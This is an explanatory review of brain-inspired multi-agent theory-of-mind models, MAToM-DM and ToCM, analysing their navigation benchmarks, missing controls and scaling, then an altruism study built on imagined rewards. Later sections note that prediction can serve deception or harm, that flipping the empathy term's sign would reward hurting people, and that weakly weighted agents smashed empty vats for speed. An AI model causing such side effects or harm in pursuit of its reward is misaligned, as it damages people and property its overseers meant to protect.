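Prediction can still help in a competition if something about the opponent stays fixed. In a third game, Raileanu and colleagues had two agents race to collect ingredients for their recipes, with too few ingredients for both to succeed. The self-modelling agent won about 75–80% of its games against each of the rival methods, which won 15–20%. Each agent kept its recipe for the whole episode, so every move the opponent made was evidence about the same goal. When the self-modelling agent worked out the opponent's recipe correctly,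 it did so within the first five steps about 80% of the time.

Raileanu and colleagues left changing opponent strategies and new partners to future work. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues still listed changing policies as a cause of inaccurate predictions. The score a model like MAToM-DM gets in competition therefore depends heavily on its opponent. If the opponent has stopped learning, Other-MAToM can simply collect a longer record, but an opponent that keeps learning can make the older part of that record misleading.

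## What the tests in cooperation and competition showed

In the abstract of the 2023 article, Zhao's team reports that MAToM-DM outperformed traditional multi-agent methods in cooperative and competitive tasks. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Neither the abstract nor the text of the *MAToM* readme lists the tasks, the rival methods or the number of runs.

Scores for the model do appear in the group's November 2023 paper on a newer model, ToCM (Theory of Collective Mind), where Zhao and colleagues compare ToCM with the earlier 2023 model, which they call MAToM. The two papers share four authors, including the first author, Zhuoya Zhao. These researchers knew how to run the older model properly, but they also had an interest in the newer one scoring higher.

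### Five navigation tasks

The comparison used two kinds of task from the multi-agent particle environments, a standard set of simple simulations in which agents move around a flat surface. In cooperative navigation, two, three or four agents must cover an equal number of goals, and any agent can take any goal. At each of 25 steps, an agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays still. All the agents share one reward, and two agents that head for the same goal waste time, so each benefits from working out where the others are going.

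Heterogeneous navigation has the same aim, but half the agents are large and slow and the other half are small and fast. Each agent must also consider the others' speeds, because a distant goal is better left to a fast agent.

Zhao and colleagues trained both models for 300,000 steps, or 12,000 episodes. The table shows the average reward per episode and its standard deviation.

| Task | MAToM | ToCM |
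|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, 2 agents | −118.39 ± 0.09 | −85.61 ± 2.26 |
| Cooperative, 3 agents | −203.10 ± 0.30 | −137.64 ± 2.51 |
| Cooperative, 4 agents | −299.30 ± 0.21 | −219.51 ± 6.55 |
| Heterogeneous, 2 agents | 4.84 ± 0.04 | 57.22 ± 3.18 |
| Heterogeneous, 4 agents | 36.81 ± 0.29 | 108.98 ± 6.77 |

Higher scores are better, so the best negative score is the one closest to zero. In the usual version of cooperative navigation, the team loses points at every step for the distance between each goal and its nearest agent. Even an excellent team scores below zero because its agents need time to reach their goals. Adding goals also adds distances to the penalty, so the lower scores with four agents do not show that four agents cooperated worse than two.

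ToCM scored 57.22 and MAToM scored 4.84, a difference of about 52 points. ToCM's score is almost 12 times MAToM's, but this ratio means very little because it depends on how the rewards are set. If every step gave one extra point, the scores would be 82.22 and 29.84. The ratio would fall below 3, even though the agents moved exactly as before and the difference between their scores stayed the same.

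ToCM clearly did better in all five tasks. Its smallest lead was 33 points and the largest standard deviation was under 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the paper reports only three random seeds. MAToM's standard deviations are surprisingly small for agents that learn by trial and error. Its runs may all have settled on the same behaviour, or they may have changed little since the start of training. An untrained agent's score would help distinguish these cases, but the table does not include one.

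### Why ToCM learned faster

ToCM uses one network to compress all the agents' observations into a list of numbers, which Zhao and colleagues call the collective mental state. A second part combines this state with the agents' actions and a memory of earlier steps to predict what comes next. Further networks turn the prediction into expected observations, actions and rewards.

ToCM learns by comparing these predictions with what happened. It uses the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and the error minus one half for larger ones. An error of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.08. An error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5, whereas half the squared error would be 4.5, so a single very bad prediction has less influence on the network.

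Agents consider ToCM's predicted observations when they choose an action, much as agents in MAToM-DM use predicted actions. They can also practise in ToCM as a simulated environment, because it predicts rewards as well as observations. An agent tries an action, ToCM predicts the result, and the agent learns from that prediction. Predicting another agent's next action would not be enough for this, because the agent also needs a predicted reward to learn from.

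Imagined practice probably explains much of ToCM's lead. The limit of 300,000 steps applied to the real environment, so ToCM's agents could get extra practice without using more steps. This is useful where real experience is expensive, as with physical robots. But Zhao and colleagues describe the result as an advantage over a short training period, and the table does not show whether MAToM would catch up with more training.

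The comparison also does not test the central claim of the 2023 article, which would require comparing MAToM's scores with those of similar agents that make no predictions. Zhao and colleagues did compare ToCM with four established methods (MAPPO, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX) and found that ToCM learned faster and performed better, but they did not show this for MAToM.

The retest also does not cover competition. The ToCM paper includes battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which a team of learning agents fights a team controlled by the game's program. Zhao and colleagues treat these as cooperative tasks because the learning agents are all on one side, and they did not run MAToM on these battles. The claim that MAToM-DM improves competition therefore still depends on the 2023 article alone.

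### Separating prediction from a bigger network

Even a large gain over ordinary agents would not prove that predicting others caused it. MAToM-DM has an additional network, and its decision-making module receives additional input, so it may learn better simply because it is a larger system, regardless of what the extra parts do.

Four control runs would help:

- **Shuffled predictions.** The decision-making module receives real predictions from the wrong moments. If the reward stays the same, the content of the predictions does not matter.
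- **A larger ordinary agent.** An agent without a predictor gets as many adjustable weights as the full model.
- **Perfect predictions.** The agent receives the others' true next actions, which shows how much a better predictor could add. Sivakumaran and colleagues ran a test like this with their language-model agent.
- **A predictor without spikes.** An ordinary network of the same size replaces MAToM-SNN.

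Suppose an ordinary agent scores −200, the full model −150 and the model with shuffled predictions −185. The full model gains 50 points over the ordinary agent, but the model still gains 15 when shuffling makes its predictions useless. Only the remaining 35 points come from predicting what the other agents will do.

The 2023 abstract mentions only the comparison with traditional methods, so it can't be used to rule out the effect of a larger network. In the ToCM paper, Zhao and colleagues report that ToCM beat the established methods in StarCraft with both spiking and ordinary decision networks. They also write that tasks of this complexity need ordinary deep networks. The benefit of ToCM therefore doesn't seem to depend on spiking neurons in the decision network, and the benefit of MAToM's predictions probably doesn't either.

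### The number of predictors

If every agent keeps a separate network for every other agent, N agents need N(N − 1) networks. Doubling the agents roughly quadruples the networks, and 100 agents would need 9,900.

Some later systems still use separate networks. In *Latent Theory of Mind* (2025), where robot arms handle objects together, one network predicts the second arm's internal state from the first arm's side, and another does the reverse. Separate networks are a design choice, though, and *ToMCAT* (2025) instead extends DeepMind's ToMnet so that a single model can make predictions about several types of agent from different observers' viewpoints.

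Neither the 2023 abstract nor the ToCM paper specifies whether MAToM's agents share their prediction networks. If they do, adding agents would not require more networks, although four agents would still have to make 12 predictions at each step. Sharing would also speed up learning, because a shared network could learn from all 12 examples of one agent observing another at each step, instead of the one example available to each separate network.

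The retest gives little evidence that the number of networks was MAToM's main weakness. If it were, ToCM's lead should grow as agents are added. In cooperative navigation, the lead per goal was 16 points with two agents, 22 with three and 20 with four. In heterogeneous navigation, it fell from 26 to 18. But the retest covered only two to four agents, and the number of networks could well become a serious problem with 20 agents.

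ToCM, the collective model, relies on agents sharing their observations. Teammates can do this, but an opponent has no reason to reveal what it sees, so ToCM cannot simply replace MAToM in a competitive game.

Cuzzolin also argues that a simulation should be specific to each agent, because each has its own mental world. As a compromise, Cuzzolin proposes starting with a model of a class of agents and developing individual models only for those the observer meets often. A delivery robot, for example, could use one model for all cyclists and another for a colleague it works with every day. This would avoid most of the 9,900 networks without assuming everyone is the same.

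### Agents that can see everything

The navigation tasks are fully observable. Every agent can see all the relevant objects, so none can have a false belief about where a goal is. Only the goal that another agent intends to take is hidden, and an observer can often guess it from that agent's position and direction. A good score may show that a model anticipates movement well, but it cannot show that the model keeps track of mistaken beliefs.

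According to Gorgan Mohammadi and Ganjtabesh, researchers judge most computational models of theory of mind by false-belief tasks, but often use other measures for models meant for more general settings. A small change to cooperative navigation would allow both kinds of measure. A goal could move while a screen blocks one agent's view. A partner that tracks beliefs should then expect this agent to go to the goal's old position, while a partner that has only learned that agents go to goals should expect it to go to the new one.

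In the ToCM paper, Zhao and colleagues accept that theory of mind should cover other mental and physical states as well as predict behaviour. However, they assessed ToCM's collective mental state by how accurately it predicted observations, because a mental state cannot be observed. This is a reasonable test of a forecasting model, but it does not show that any part of the collective state corresponds to a belief. For Cuzzolin, a machine theory of mind must also explain why others act as they do, which systems that only predict trajectories cannot do.

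### From simulated partners to people

MAToM's agents learned alongside partners that were always available for more training. A person making one move per second would need more than 83 hours to complete 300,000 steps. People also have far more than five possible actions, and they may behave differently because they know they are working with a machine.

Zhang, Wang and Wen (2024) had a different kind of agent, based on a large language model, work with people in real time in a shared workspace. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to team performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel better understood by it. Two-way communication lowered team performance, and most participants thought that talking to the agent added to their burden.

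These results show that a theory-of-mind module can improve people's impression of an agent without improving the outcome of working with it. Using such modules to increase trust might therefore lead people to rely more on an agent that is no more reliable than before. The results don't transfer directly to MAToM-DM, which works very differently.

### Does predicting others make AI trustworthy?

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, in its press text on the 2023 article, presented brain-inspired theory of mind as a way to make AI more trustworthy. This fits the long-term goal that Zhao gives for the group's research in *Zhuoya Zhao*, a profile on BrainCog's website, which is to build a spiking network for "safe and interpretable decision-making".

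Being able to inspect an agent's predictions can help explain its mistakes. If a warehouse robot drives into the path of a forklift, an engineer can check whether the robot's predictor expected the forklift to turn. A wrong prediction points to a fault in the predictor, while a correct one suggests the fault lies in how the robot chose its action. An ordinary agent has no separate prediction to inspect. However, the decision-making module in MAToM-DM is itself a trained network, so a readable prediction explains only part of the agent's behaviour.

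Safety also depends on the agent's goal, which a prediction does not determine. Suppose agent A expects agent B to go to target 2. A should go to target 5 if it earns points when the two cover different targets, but to target 2 if it earns points by catching B. Whether A uses the same prediction to help or harm B depends on the reward. The 2023 article claims that the model improves competition as well as cooperation, which is a good reason not to equate theory of mind with goodwill.

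Basing a theory-of-mind model on the brain does not ensure that an agent will help others. People use theory of mind to deceive as well as to cooperate, and in the scans by Lissek and colleagues, stories of either kind activated the temporoparietal junction. In the 2022 rescue experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the bystander helped because the researchers had given it a fixed rule to do so.

### Adding a motive to help

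In January 2025, members of the same group published *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues), a study of how an agent might come to help others without a direct reward. Its scenario comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

The agent moves around a small grid. It gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. Some cells contain vats, and a vat may hold a trapped person. The agent can smash any vat next to it, but the environment neither rewards it for a rescue nor penalises it for the damage. If the agent walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends.

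The motive to help comes from imagined rewards. Tong and colleagues generate a set of random reward functions, each of which assigns arbitrary values to what an agent might do in each situation. From its own experience, the agent learns how much it could earn in different situations under each function. Being trapped is bad under almost all of them, because a trapped agent can't get to wherever the rewards are high. The agent then applies these estimates to the other person's situation:

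R_emp = average over i of [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, nothing)]

Here Qᵢ is the estimated value under random reward function i, s_other is the other person's situation and a is the action the agent is considering. R_emp is positive when the action leaves the other person better off than doing nothing would. If smashing a vat raises the estimated value from 3 to 8 under one function and from 5 to 6 under another, R_emp is 3.

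A second term, R_nse, penalises side effects in a similar way. It averages the losses that an action causes to the agent's own future possibilities and ignores the gains. The full reward is

R_total = (R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

where R_env is the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, and α and β set the importance of avoiding damage and helping others.

This method has an advantage over asking what the agent would do in the other's place, because being free to move is useful for nearly any goal, even if the other person's goal is completely different from the agent's. But the agent does need to be vulnerable to the same danger. Tong and colleagues let it fall into vats for this reason. A robot that could climb out of any vat would not learn from its own experience that people need rescuing.

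The researchers tested the terms separately in four layouts that contained a trapped person. The table shows the percentage of people rescued over the last 100 training episodes.

| Layout | Goal reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Person to the side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| C-shaped | 0.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
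| Detour needed | 3.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The first row shows that behaviour can be misleading evidence of a motive. An agent that pursued only the goal rescued almost everyone in the basic layout, because smashing the vat opened a shorter route, but it rescued nobody when the person was off to the side. With the empathy term, the agent went out of its way to rescue the person, which is much better evidence that the person's situation affected its choices.

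The side-effect penalty mattered most when nobody was trapped. In the basic layout without a person, agents with both the empathy term and the penalty left 99.2% of the vats intact, compared with 0.7% for agents with only the empathy term. In the C-shaped layout, agents with both terms left only 66.6% intact. Tong and colleagues say in their summary that the method avoids side effects in all six layouts, which seems too generous given the C-shaped result.

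The study gives the agent a motive to help others, which MAToM-DM's predictions don't provide, but it doesn't test that motive and those predictions together. The trapped person never moves and the agent can see the whole grid, so the agent doesn't need to predict anyone's actions or detect a false belief. The method worked with both spiking and ordinary networks, so the altruism didn't depend on spiking neurons.

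The designers still decide how much weight the agent gives to considerations other than its own goal. When Tong and colleagues set α and β to 1, the lowest value they tried, the agent sometimes smashed empty vats to reach its goal sooner. Reversing the sign of the empathy term would use the same estimates of what is good for other people to reward the agent for making them worse off. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that the incentive does not require the agent to understand human morality.
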